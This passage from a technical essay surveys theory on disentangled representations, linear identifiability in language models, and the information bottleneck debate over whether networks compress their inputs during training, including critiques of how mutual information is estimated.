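The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises divergence of the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$ with independent components. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. Averaged over the dataset, the divergence equals $I(x;z) + D_{KL}(q(z)\|p(z))$, where $q(z)$ is the distribution of sampled vectors over all images. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits how much information the vector carries about the image and also pushes the components towards independence. Kim and Mnih considered limiting this information unnecessary and undesirable, so their FactorVAE adds a penalty on total correlation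 alone. The β-TCVAE does the same with a different estimator. Two versions of DIP-VAE penalise covariances between components. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on information and relaxes it during training.

Locatello and colleagues used these six methods to train 12,600 models with the same architecture, covering seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The random seed accounted for the other 41 percent, so a model with a poor penalty strength could outscore one with a good penalty strength if it had a better seed.

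The study also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, among other quantities, did not reliably predict the disentanglement scores. Settings chosen on a labelled dataset did not transfer well either. When both the dataset and the metric changed, they did at least as well as random settings in only 54.9 percent of trials. The study fixed its six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. The experiment is also old now, and it used small, mostly synthetic images. Still, if the training objective can't distinguish entangled solutions from disentangled ones, we would expect it to be hard to choose among seeds.

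### What extra knowledge helps

One remedy is to use a second observed variable, $u$, such as the time of a recording or a class label. The factors must be independent given $u$, but their distributions must change with $u$. Suppose two normal factors both have variance 1 by day, but the first has variance 4 at night. After a 45-degree rotation, the rotated components have covariance zero by day but −1.5 at night, so requiring independence at both times rules out the rotation.

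Hyvärinen and others had used this idea in non-linear ICA to recover the factors up to trivial transformations. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applied it to VAEs, so that the model could be trained by maximising a bound on the likelihood instead of by a more heuristic scheme. The approach works only if $u$ changes the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. For example, a label that affects both variances equally would not remove the rotation ambiguity.

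Pairs of inputs can also help. If two pictures are known to share one factor, training can require some component of the representation to be equal for both. A representation with separate factors meets this requirement, but in the 45-degree rotation both components differ whenever the pictures differ in the other factor. Nobody has to specify the factor's value or even which factor the pictures share. But if colour and texture always change or stay the same together, the pairs give no reason to separate them.

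A third approach relies on sparsity. Suppose a network learns many tasks, such as deciding whether an object is red, that each depend on only a few factors. If one component of the representation encodes colour, a predictor can use that component alone. If the representation is rotated, colour is spread across several components and the predictor has to use them all. Lachapelle and others proved in 2023 that learning many such tasks yields disentangled representations if the training penalises predictors that use many components. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, do without this penalty, but their theorem uses a weaker notion of disentanglement.

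### Many tasks at once

Vafidis and colleagues consider a network that receives a series of observations of $D$ hidden factors $x^*$. Each observation is made by adding fresh normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x^*$ and passing the result through an unknown one-to-one function, which may be highly non-linear. At the end, the network answers $N_{task}$ yes-or-no questions about whether $x^*$ lies above various linear boundaries ($c_i \cdot x^* > b_i$). An optimal network gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question.

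The theorem requires at least as many tasks as factors ($N_{task} \ge D$), vectors $c_i$ that span all $D$ dimensions, and noise greater than zero. Under these conditions, any optimal network must encode the best estimate $\mu$ of the hidden factors. If its output function is a sigmoid or something similar, a linear readout can recover $\mu$ approximately from the network's state. If the boundaries are also random and $N_{task}$ is much larger than $D$, the directions that encode different factors are close to orthogonal.

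The argument resembles finding a position from distances to landmarks. After $t$ observations, the correct probability for a boundary with a unit vector $c_i$ is

$$\hat Y_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\,(c_i\cdot\mu - b_i)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Inverting $\Phi$ gives the distance from $\mu$ to the boundary, and $D$ distances in independent directions determine $\mu$. For example, let there be two factors and two questions, "is $x_1$ above 0?" and "is $x_2$ above 0?", with $\sigma/\sqrt{t} = 0.1$. Answers of 0.84 and 0.5 imply that $\mu$ is 0.1 above the first boundary and exactly on the second, so $\mu = (0.1, 0)$. The readout is roughly linear because a sigmoid has nearly the same shape as $\Phi$, so inverting $\Phi$ almost undoes it.

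This is why the theorem needs noise. Without it, a perfect classifier would output 1 for every point above a boundary, however far away, and the outputs would show only which region the point was in.

None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, since the task labels are a form of supervision. But the labels can't distinguish the original factors from an invertible linear mixture of them, because the boundaries could be adjusted to match the mixture and every label would stay the same. "Disentangled" here means that factors lie along nearly orthogonal directions, not that each has its own neuron. Vafidis and colleagues defend this broader usage, and most neurons in their trained networks responded to more than one factor.

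The researchers tested the theorem with recurrent networks, which update a hidden state after each observation. The networks had 64 units and received 20 observations of two factors through a fixed random network. After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a linear decoder for the factors, using data from three quadrants of the factor space. In the fourth quadrant, the decoder explained a median of 96 percent of the factors' variance, compared with 97 percent when its training data covered all four. With more factors, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and improved once the numbers were equal, though more gradually in recurrent networks with many factors.

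More noise during training also improved decoding in the unseen quadrant, even though it lowered the networks' accuracy on the tasks. Training on one task at a time made decoding worse. When a cue indicated which of two tasks a recurrent network should perform, the network developed a separate mechanism for each, and the researchers could no longer decode both factors.

The results held for small transformers that used the GPT-2 architecture but not its pretrained weights. They had one layer, 64 numbers per position and eight attention heads, and they received the same numerical observations instead of text. The factors could be decoded from them almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as factors. Their directions for different factors were nearly orthogonal by then, whereas the recurrent networks needed many more tasks to reach this. The theorem doesn't predict this difference between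 architectures.

*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues, 2021) also found that, on synthetic datasets, training a network on several tasks through shared layers seemed to encourage disentanglement.

### What next-token prediction determines

Vafidis and colleagues suggest that their reasoning might extend to language models, since predicting the next token requires competence at many things, but they have not proved it. Existing theorems about language models start instead from the output softmax. If $f(x)$ is the final vector for a context $x$ and $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$, the probability $p(y|x)$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$.

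Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked how much two models can differ internally if they make identical predictions. Fix a reference token $y_0$ and let $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$. The log-ratio of the probabilities of $y$ and $y_0$ is $f(x)\cdot g_0(y)$, so this product must be the same in both models. Suppose that both use $d$ dimensions, and that in one of them the vectors $f(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions and so do the differences $g_0(y)$. This is the diversity condition. One can then choose $d$ tokens whose differences are linearly independent, make them the columns of an invertible matrix $L$, and let $\tilde L$ hold the same tokens' differences in the other model. Equal products mean that $L^\top f(x) = \tilde L^\top \tilde f(x)$, and therefore

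$$f(x) = M\tilde f(x), \qquad M = (L^\top)^{-1}\tilde L^\top,$$

for every context. The diversity condition also guarantees that $M$ is invertible.

The two representations are thus the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This is strong agreement, but it does not imply that either representation is disentangled, because $M$ can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates. Two directions that are orthogonal in one model may be nearly parallel in the other. Real models never make identical predictions, but Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that learned representations came closer to linear equivalence as the models' capacity and the amount of data increased.

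Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition and the requirement that the models' vectors have the same number of dimensions. Suppose a model uses three dimensions but all its differences $g_0(y)$ lie in one plane. The component of $f(x)$ perpendicular to that plane never affects a prediction, so another model can distort it in any way, even non-linearly, and still make the same predictions. Their theorem states that two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear transformation relates the parts of their vectors that do affect predictions. Those parts have the same number of dimensions in every model that makes the same predictions, however long its vectors are.

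They then asked which linear patterns must be common to all such models. A well-known example is that the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the dimensions that affect predictions, this holds exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}|x)}{p(\text{easiest}|x)} = \beta \log\frac{p(\text{lucky}|x)}{p(\text{luckiest}|x)}$$

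for some fixed $\beta \neq 0$ and every context $x$. The pattern is therefore a fact about the predictions, and either all models that make those predictions have it or none do. The same is true, under a similar restriction, of some forms of linear probing, such as reading from a text's vector how the model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?"

This theorem does not explain why language models have these patterns, and it would apply equally to patterns among nonsense strings. It also assumes a shared vocabulary and exactly equal predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the whole vectors, where the theorem allows large distortions. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours tidier solutions.

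Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, tried to connect the representation to human concepts. They assume that hidden discrete concepts $c$, such as topic and sentiment, generate both the context and the next token, and that the model predicts perfectly. Their theorem gives

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i|x)\big]_i + b,$$

where the bracket lists the log-probability, given the context, of every possible combination of concept values. The concepts may depend on each other in any way. The approximation requires a diversity condition on the tokens, and the context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. Learning which of the chosen tokens came next must also change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. Liu and colleagues consider this last condition natural because each concept can produce many different tokens. It seems demanding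 to me­re intuition, however, since "goal" and "senate" point to rather different topics.

The theorem also does not generally let us recover the probability of each combination of concepts from a model's vector. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, while the vector may have 4,096 entries, and a linear map $A$ that compresses a billion numbers into 4,096 is not invertible. Liu and colleagues leave separating individual concepts to future work. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at a version of this.

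Nobody can list all the concepts behind real text, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theorem. For each of 27 two-valued concepts, they took pairs of words that differed only in that concept and computed the difference between the two words' representations in Pythia and LLaMA-2 models. They also trained a linear classifier for each concept. Each classifier's direction aligned well with its own concept's difference and much less with the others, as the theorem predicts. This is fairly weak evidence, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs used to compute the differences and would probably have aligned with them even if the theorem were false.

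### Does disentanglement help generalisation?

A common argument for disentanglement is that it should let models learn later tasks from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from their models' representations. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000, and found that models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. Higher scores went with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, but this correlation was weak or absent on some other datasets. It might have arisen because some scores partly measure how much information a representation contains. Steenbrugge and others had reported better generalisation in abstract reasoning with β-VAE features, but Locatello and colleagues doubted that disentanglement was the cause.

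Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that few of their models were well disentangled, so the study behind their negative result could not show what a reliably disentangled representation would do. In the longer 2020 version, they concluded only that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

Vafidis and colleagues got a more favourable result. The closer the factors' directions were to orthogonal, the better a decoder trained on three quadrants did in the fourth. This is a correlation across small networks on an artificial task, and only the decoder was generalising, because the networks themselves had trained on all four quadrants. The researchers partly addressed this by training networks on two factors with a correlation of up to 0.97, which left much of the factor space almost unseen. Decoding over the whole space was still very good, and it became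 much worse only when the correlation was perfect.

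## Do networks discard information about their inputs as they learn?

A network can separate the factors behind its data without losing any of them. Much of the information theory of deep learning starts instead from the aim of discarding whatever the task doesn't need. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) illustrated this aim with speech in *The information bottleneck method*. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so a code that only has to preserve the words can be much shorter than one that has to reproduce the sound. They defined the relevant information in a signal $x$ as the information that helps to predict a second variable $y$, such as the transcript.

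### The information bottleneck objective

Let $z$ be a compressed representation of $x$, produced by a rule $p(z|x)$ that may involve chance. The information bottleneck method looks for the rule that minimises

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y).$$

The first term penalizes each bit that $z$ retains about the input $x$, and the second rewards each bit that $z$ carries about $y$. The multiplier $\beta$ weights the second term against the first, so an extra bit about $x$ is worth keeping only if it brings at least $1/\beta$ bits about $y$. When $\beta$ is zero, the best rule maps every input to the same point. As $\beta$ grows, the best rule keeps finer distinctions between inputs.

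Tishby and colleagues showed that the best rule has the form

$$p(z|x) = \frac{p(z)}{Z(x,\beta)}\exp\!\Big(-\beta\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|z)\big)\Big),$$

where $Z(x,\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An input tends to go to the codes whose predictions about $y$ resemble its own, so two inputs with the same implications for $y$ share codes however different they look. The formula is only an implicit solution, because $p(y|z)$ itself depends on the rule. In practice, one computes the two in turn until they stop changing.

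For the eight-sided die from earlier, let $y$ be whether the roll is odd. A representation that keeps the whole roll scores $3 - \beta$, one that keeps only whether it is odd or even scores $1 - \beta$, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. For any $\beta$ above 1, the odd-or-even representation scores lowest. It is sufficient, since it keeps all the roll's information about $y$, and minimal, since no sufficient representation keeps less information about the roll.

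### Fitting, then compression

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed treating each layer of a deep network as a representation $z$ and plotting it on a graph they called the information plane, with $I(x;z)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(z;y)$ on the vertical. The data processing inequality implies that neither quantity can rise from one layer to the next. The information bottleneck bound is the curve showing the highest possible $I(z;y)$ at each value of $I(x;z)$.

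Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked each layer's position on this plane during training. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings, all equally likely, with each bit standing for a point on a sphere. The yes-or-no label depended on a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere is rotated. The labels were slightly random, which left 0.99 bits of mutual information between input and label. The network had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit applied the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bins each input's activations fell into.

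For the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, the estimate of $I(x;z)$ fell, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. The 50 networks they trained from different random weights followed similar paths, and the layers ended up very close to the bound. During compression, the layers' information about the label mostly kept rising when the training set covered 85 percent of the inputs, but fell when it covered only 5 percent.

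They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. After about 350 passes through the training data, the average gradient became much smaller than its fluctuations between batches. They argued that the weights then drifted almost at random, constrained only by having to keep the training error low, and that this drift erased details of the input that the label didn't depend on. They believed this was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

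This is a very broad conclusion to draw from such small problems, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that it needed checking on larger ones. They measured mutual information only for synthetic tasks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they examined only the gradients and inferred from them that compression would occur. Later papers sometimes wrongly say that the mutual information experiment used MNIST.

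### How a bin can create compression

The network itself has no bins. Suppose that $x$ is equally likely to be any of the eight values −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that a unit computes $\tanh(wx)$. For any weight $w$ other than zero, the eight inputs produce eight different activations, so the mutual information is always 3 bits. Sorting the activations into 30 bins gives something else:

| Weight | Activations for $x$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Estimate from bins | True value |
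|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.197, 0.380, 0.537, 0.664 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

When the weight is very small, all the positive inputs fall in one bin and all the negative inputs in another. When the weight is large, the unit saturates and again only two bins are used. As the weight grows, the information estimate rises and then falls, which looks like fitting followed by compression, even though the unit never loses information about its input.

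If an input $x$ can be any real number, the exact activation it produces determines $x$ to unlimited decimal places, so the mutual information between them is infinite. Grouping activations into bins always gives a finite value, but that value depends on the bin width.

### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues based their objection on this problem in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019; an earlier version was presented at a conference in 2018). They reproduced the original result with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code, then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which saturates on only one side and was used in the first section's edge detector. In every ReLU layer, the estimate of $I(x;z)$ rose throughout training. A larger network trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator, except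 that its output layer, which did not use ReLU, still compressed.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that the randomness of small batches causes compression. Training on the full dataset at every step removes this randomness, yet the tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with small batches. The change in the gradients also appeared in networks that never compressed. Deep linear networks, for which one can calculate the mutual information exactly under an assumed level of noise, could generalise well without compressing. They found no evident causal connection between compression and generalisation.

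Lorenzen and colleagues recount in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) that a response on the review site OpenReview accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing "how to estimate mutual information correctly". Saxe and colleagues got similar results with two other standard estimators, but their more basic reply was that the mutual information in these networks is infinite, so no estimator can find a correct finite value. Researchers have to assume some noise or rounding to get a finite number, and networks of this kind contain neither, apart from the tiny rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

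Goldfeld and others dealt with this in 2019 by adding random noise to the output of each unit as part of the network's operation, so the network itself could not reliably distinguish activations that were too close together. This made the mutual information finite and meaningful. They observed compression in some of these networks and traced it to activations for inputs of the same class gathering into tight clusters. They argued that binned estimates for ordinary networks also measure this clustering rather than a loss of information.

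A weaker version of the theory could still hold. When Saxe and colleagues used inputs in which some dimensions were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those dimensions, even though their total information about the input rose. This loss happened during fitting, not in a later phase. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Gabrié and others found compression can occur with ReLU when the task has both relevant and irrelevant information.

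Kolchinsky and others raised a separate objection in 2019, about labels that the input fully determines. In the die example, a compromise that reveals odd or even half the time and otherwise reveals nothing scores $\frac{1}{2}(1-\beta)$. If $\beta$ is above 1, revealing odd or even every time is better, and if $\beta$ is below 1, revealing nothing is better. At exactly 1, all three tie, so no value of $\beta$ singles out the compromise. Most image classification datasets give each picture a single label, so they lack the gradual trade-off that successive layers were supposed to follow. If the output layer predicts the label almost perfectly, every earlier layer must also have almost all the information about it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had explicitly excluded fully deterministic labels, but theirs were close to deterministic, since the input provided 0.99 bits of information about the label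 out of a possible 1.

Lorenzen and colleagues then removed the estimation problem. They trained quantised networks, in which every activation can take only a limited set of values, and computed the mutual information exactly. A saturated unit in such a network does lose information, because 0.99999 and 0.9999998 may round to the same number. All layers showed a fitting phase. The output layer compressed in every experiment, as expected of a layer that reduces an image to a label, but whether the hidden layers compressed depended on the activation function. Compression is therefore not just an artefact of measurement, but it is not a general feature of learning either.

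Studies of larger networks have not settled the question. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* cites a study that found both phases in VGG16, an image classifier. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review by Geiger that found it more likely that compression does not occur. Even *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote, calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent.

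Compression could still be useful where it does occur. In 2023, Kawaguchi and others proved an upper bound on the gap between training and test error, which falls as the representation keeps less information about the input beyond what the label gives. But if the same dataset trained the layers that compute the representation, the bound also includes the information that those layers' weights hold about that dataset. The network that memorised 1,000 coin tosses, from the first section, shows why this is needed. Its yes-or-no answers are extremely compressed, but it can't predict a new toss. Because this is only an upper bound, a network that compresses very little can still generalise well.

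### Compression in small transformers

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) studied this question in transformers. They trained small models from scratch to translate sentences into formal expressions, such as database queries. The models had a two-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder, with vectors of 64, 128 or 256 numbers. For each coordinate of the encoder's output, Conklin and Smith divided the range from its lowest to its highest value into equal bins and computed the entropy, then averaged over coordinates.

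On the larger of two datasets, the mid-sized model reached nearly perfect training accuracy by step 1,000. Its entropy then fell slowly over many thousands of steps. Over the same period, its vectors became more informative about pairs of adjacent words, so they weren't simply losing detail. Larger models compressed more. The mid-sized model's accuracy on a harder test set, with familiar words in new combinations, did not begin to rise until about 10,000 steps after it had mastered the training data, and it reached only 7.6 percent by the end.

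Conklin and Smith cite Goldfeld and colleagues' objection and accept that their measure reflects clustering more than true entropy. Their measure also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a vector has two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average entropy per coordinate is 1 bit. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate takes three values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average rises to 1.5 bits, although the vector contains the same information.

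### Pretraining as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured much larger models. They argue that a language model compresses its training data in the way that an MP3 file compresses music, by dropping what its purpose doesn't require. Binning every coordinate of a large model would take too much memory, so they used an estimator called soft entropy, from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It works as follows:

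1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions and compute the cosine of the angle between the vector and each of them.
3. Convert the 100 cosines into probabilities with a softmax, which gives nearby directions more weight.
4. Average these probabilities over all the vectors and compute the entropy of the result. Divide by $\log 100$, so that the highest possible value is 1, and average over layers.

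Repeating step 4 for only those vectors that belong to a given input $x$ gives a conditional entropy, and the estimated mutual information is

$$I(x;z) = H(z) - \sum_x p(x)\, H(z|x).$$

Ideally, $x$ would be all the text up to the current position and $y$ all the text after it. Most long passages occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues used one to four tokens on each side. In the simplest version, $x$ is the current token and $y$ is the next one. They computed the estimates from 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text.

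Conklin and colleagues focused on OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimates of $I(z;y)$ and $I(x;z)$ both rose at first. Later, as the improvement in next-token prediction levelled off, $I(x;z)$ for the current token fell while $I(z;y)$ stayed about the same. With wider contexts, both quantities fell. They suggest that both fell because the text before a point and the text after it come from the same source, so a model can hardly compress one without the other. The two phases also appeared when they replaced C4 with two other datasets.

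The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not. After the first phase, its ratio of $I(z;y)$ to $I(x;z)$ oscillated and slowly got worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 went through both phases but did not reach the ratios of the larger OLMo2 models. In the older Pythia family, by contrast, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress so much data and that the larger Pythia model was trained on too little, since Pythia's training set was about 7.5 percent the size of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2's. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and together they could explain almost any outcome.

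Conklin and colleagues then compared these information measurements for 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The ratio of $I(z;y)$ to $I(x;z)$, which they call optimality, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score. The correlation for $I(x;z)$ alone was −0.38, so models with less information about the current token tended to score higher. For $I(z;y)$ alone, the correlation was 0.08. Optimality did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (correlation 0.07).

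Average performance correlated most strongly, at 0.76, with the mutual information between a model's activations and whether human raters had preferred or rejected the input text. This may be partly because the preferred texts were often the more correct ones. All these correlations call for some caution, because models in the same family share data and training methods and are not really independent cases.

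### Does the new estimator escape the old objections?

Networks probably don't forget their inputs as they learn, if "forgetting" means losing information in Shannon's sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method that provably recovers the exact prompt from a language model's internal states. The method relies on a theorem that, under certain conditions, different prompts never produce the same vector. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all these conditions, and the remaining difficulty is recovering the prompt efficiently. A vector that determines the whole prompt also determines the current token, so the true $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy of $x$ at every checkpoint where the theorem holds, and can't fall during training. The mutual information is finite because text is discrete, but otherwise this is the same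 as the case of the eight inputs and the tanh unit. Rounding in a real computer might give a few prompts the same vector, but this would hardly explain a steady decline.

Suppose we draw one of the 100 reference directions at random, using the probabilities from step 3. The soft entropy estimate is exactly the mutual information between $x$ and this draw, averaged over layers. A draw from 100 options can carry at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. The highest value that Conklin and colleagues report for the current token in any fully trained open model is 0.15 on their scale, which is about 1 bit. The vector still contains the rest of the information about the token, which the draw loses. This is essentially Saxe and colleagues' objection to bins, since the randomness comes from the measurement and not from the model.

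The new estimator avoids the specific fault in the tanh experiments. Multiplying every vector by ten leaves all the directions unchanged, so growing weights alone can't create the appearance of compression. However, adding the same vector to every activation can still create it. For example, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) point in different directions. Adding (10, 0) to each gives (11, 0), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (10, −1), which all lie within 6 degrees of the horizontal axis. The estimated information drops to almost nothing, even though a later layer could undo the change by subtracting (10, 0). Conklin's thesis notes that soft entropy is related to anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to crowd into a narrow cone.

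No one knows whether a shift like this contributed to the OLMo2 results. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases when they used 50 reference directions instead of 100 and when they gave every token equal weight, but neither check would detect such a shift. A simple test would be to subtract the average vector at each checkpoint before measuring.

Another problem with the claim that the models approach "optimal" compression is that Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true information bottleneck bound for large vocabularies. They instead used the straight line $I(z;y) = I(x;z)$, which they acknowledge is generally looser. Kolchinsky's objection doesn't apply directly, since the next token is usually uncertain, but that uncertainty means even the best possible representation may fall short of the line.

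The line is also not a strict limit when $x$ is only the current token, because $z$ depends on earlier tokens too. Suppose the current token is always "of" in a set of texts. It has no entropy, so $I(x;z)$ is zero. If some of the texts read "the United States of" and others "the Bank of", $z$ can still contain substantial information about the next token, which puts it above the line. Some of the four-token estimates did cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data and closeness to the line. That may be right, but estimates could also cross it with perfect data.

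The remaining finding is that, in the larger OLMo2 models, a vector's approximate direction becomes less informative about the current token late in pretraining but stays about as informative about the next one. This could help a model if later layers respond mainly to approximate directions, but the correlations with benchmark scores don't establish that. Conklin and colleagues propose using optimality to decide when to stop pretraining or which checkpoint to keep, and leave testing this to future work.

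## Does limiting the information in the weights produce disentangled representations?

Achille and Soatto applied the information bottleneck to a network's weights instead of its activations. They wanted to explain why networks seem to learn representations that ignore irrelevant variation and separate the factors behind the data, even though the usual training loss rewards neither. They argue that if the weights hold little information about the training set, the activations must have both properties. The argument is much stronger for ignoring irrelevant variation than for separating the factors.

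### Why minimal representations ignore nuisances

A nuisance $n$ is a variable that affects the input $x$ but is independent of the label $y$, such as the position of a handwritten digit when the task is to read it. Let $z$ be a sufficient representation, so that $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$, and suppose that $n$ affects $z$ only through $x$. Achille and Soatto limit what $z$ can reveal about $n$ in three steps:

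1. The label and the nuisance are connected to $z$ only through $x$, so the data processing inequality gives $I(z;y,n) \le I(z;x)$.
2. The left side splits into $I(z;n) + I(z;y|n)$. The second term is what $z$ reveals about the label to someone who already knows the nuisance.
3. Since $n$ and $y$ are independent, knowing $n$ can only increase what $z$ reveals about $y$. Therefore $I(z;y|n) \ge I(z;y) = I(x;y)$.

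Putting these together gives

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

If $z$ keeps 4 bits of information about the input and 1 bit is needed to predict the label, at most 3 bits can be about a nuisance. If $z$ keeps only the 1 bit needed to predict the label, it contains no information about any nuisance.

There is also a result in the other direction, which uses the fact that for any discrete label, the input can be written as a function of the label and some nuisance. In the eight-sided die example, with odd or even as the label, the nuisance is which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 contains the roll. A representation that keeps the whole roll has 3 bits, of which 1 is about the label and 2 are about this nuisance. When the input fully determines the label, any surplus information in a sufficient representation is therefore about some nuisance, so being minimal is equivalent to being as invariant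 as possible. When the input doesn't fully determine the label, the equivalence holds up to an error of at most $H(y|x)$.

A variable counts as a nuisance only if it is independent of the label. If most photographs of cows show grass, the background is not a nuisance, and the theorem does not imply that a network will ignore it.

The theorem also doesn't concern disentanglement. Any invertible recoding of $z$ is just as sufficient, minimal and invariant as $z$, but it may mix the components. Achille and Soatto therefore add a separate requirement for disentanglement, that $z$ have the lowest total correlation among these equivalent representations. They had already used total correlation to measure disentanglement in *Information Dropout* (2016), where they considered adding it as a penalty but then assumed independent activations instead.

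### Overfitting as information in the weights

Networks that classify usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which adds up $-\log q(y|x,w)$ over the training examples, where $q(y|x,w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the correct label. Let $X$ and $Y$ be all the training inputs and labels, and let $\theta$ be the unknown parameters of the process that generated them. Achille and Soatto split the expected loss, $H_{p,q}(Y|X,w)$, into four parts:

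$$\text{expected loss} = \text{unavoidable error} + \text{missed information} + \text{inefficiency} - \text{memorised information}.$$

- The first term, $H(Y|X,\theta)$, is the error that would remain even if one knew $\theta$.
- The second, $I(\theta;Y|X,w)$, is the information about $\theta$ that the labels contain and the weights have missed.
- The third is the average KL divergence between the best predictions that one could make from the weights, $p(Y|X,w)$, and the network's own, $q(Y|X,w)$.
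- The fourth, $I(Y;w|X,\theta)$, is the information about the labels that the weights have memorised and that has nothing to do with $\theta$.

The fourth term has a minus sign, so memorising reduces the loss. In the first section's example of 1,000 photographs labelled by coin tosses, the first term is 1,000 bits. If a network memorises every toss, the fourth term is also 1,000 bits and the second and third are zero, so the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing that applies to a new photograph.

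Adding the fourth term back to the loss would remove this incentive, but computing it is at least as hard as fitting the model. Achille and Soatto instead penalise a larger quantity, the total information that the weights hold about the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = H_{p,q}(Y|X,w) + \beta\, I(w;\mathcal{D}).$$

Here a larger $\beta$ means less information, whereas in Tishby and colleagues' formula it means more. The penalty affects memorising more than learning because describing $\theta$ takes at most $H(\theta)$ of information, however large the dataset, while memorising labels takes more with every example.

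Suppose the labels are random, with ten equally likely classes. Each label then has an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. Memorising one reduces the first term of the loss by 2.30 nats and increases the second by $2.30\beta$. A network should therefore memorise all the labels when $\beta$ is below 1 and none when it is above 1.

### Measuring the information with noise

$I(w;\mathcal{D})$ is the average KL divergence between $q(w|\mathcal{D})$, the distribution of weights after training on a given dataset, and $q(w)$, their distribution over all datasets and training runs. Nobody can compute $q(w)$ for a real network, but replacing it with any fixed distribution $p(w)$ gives an upper bound on $I(w;\mathcal{D})$.

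Achille and Soatto obtain a simple formula for this bound by making the weights noisy. Each weight is $w_i = \epsilon_i \hat w_i$, where training sets $\hat w_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is a random multiplier with a log-normal distribution, a mean of 1 and a variance of $e^{\alpha_i} - 1$. For $p(w)$ they use a density proportional to $1/|w|$ for each weight, which treats all scales alike. The bound becomes

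$$\tilde I(w;\mathcal{D}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\alpha_i + C.$$

More noise means less information. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, for example, removes about 1.15 nats per weight. The constant $C$ is arbitrary because the density $1/|w|$ integrates to infinity and cannot be a true probability distribution, so only differences in $\tilde I$ are meaningful.

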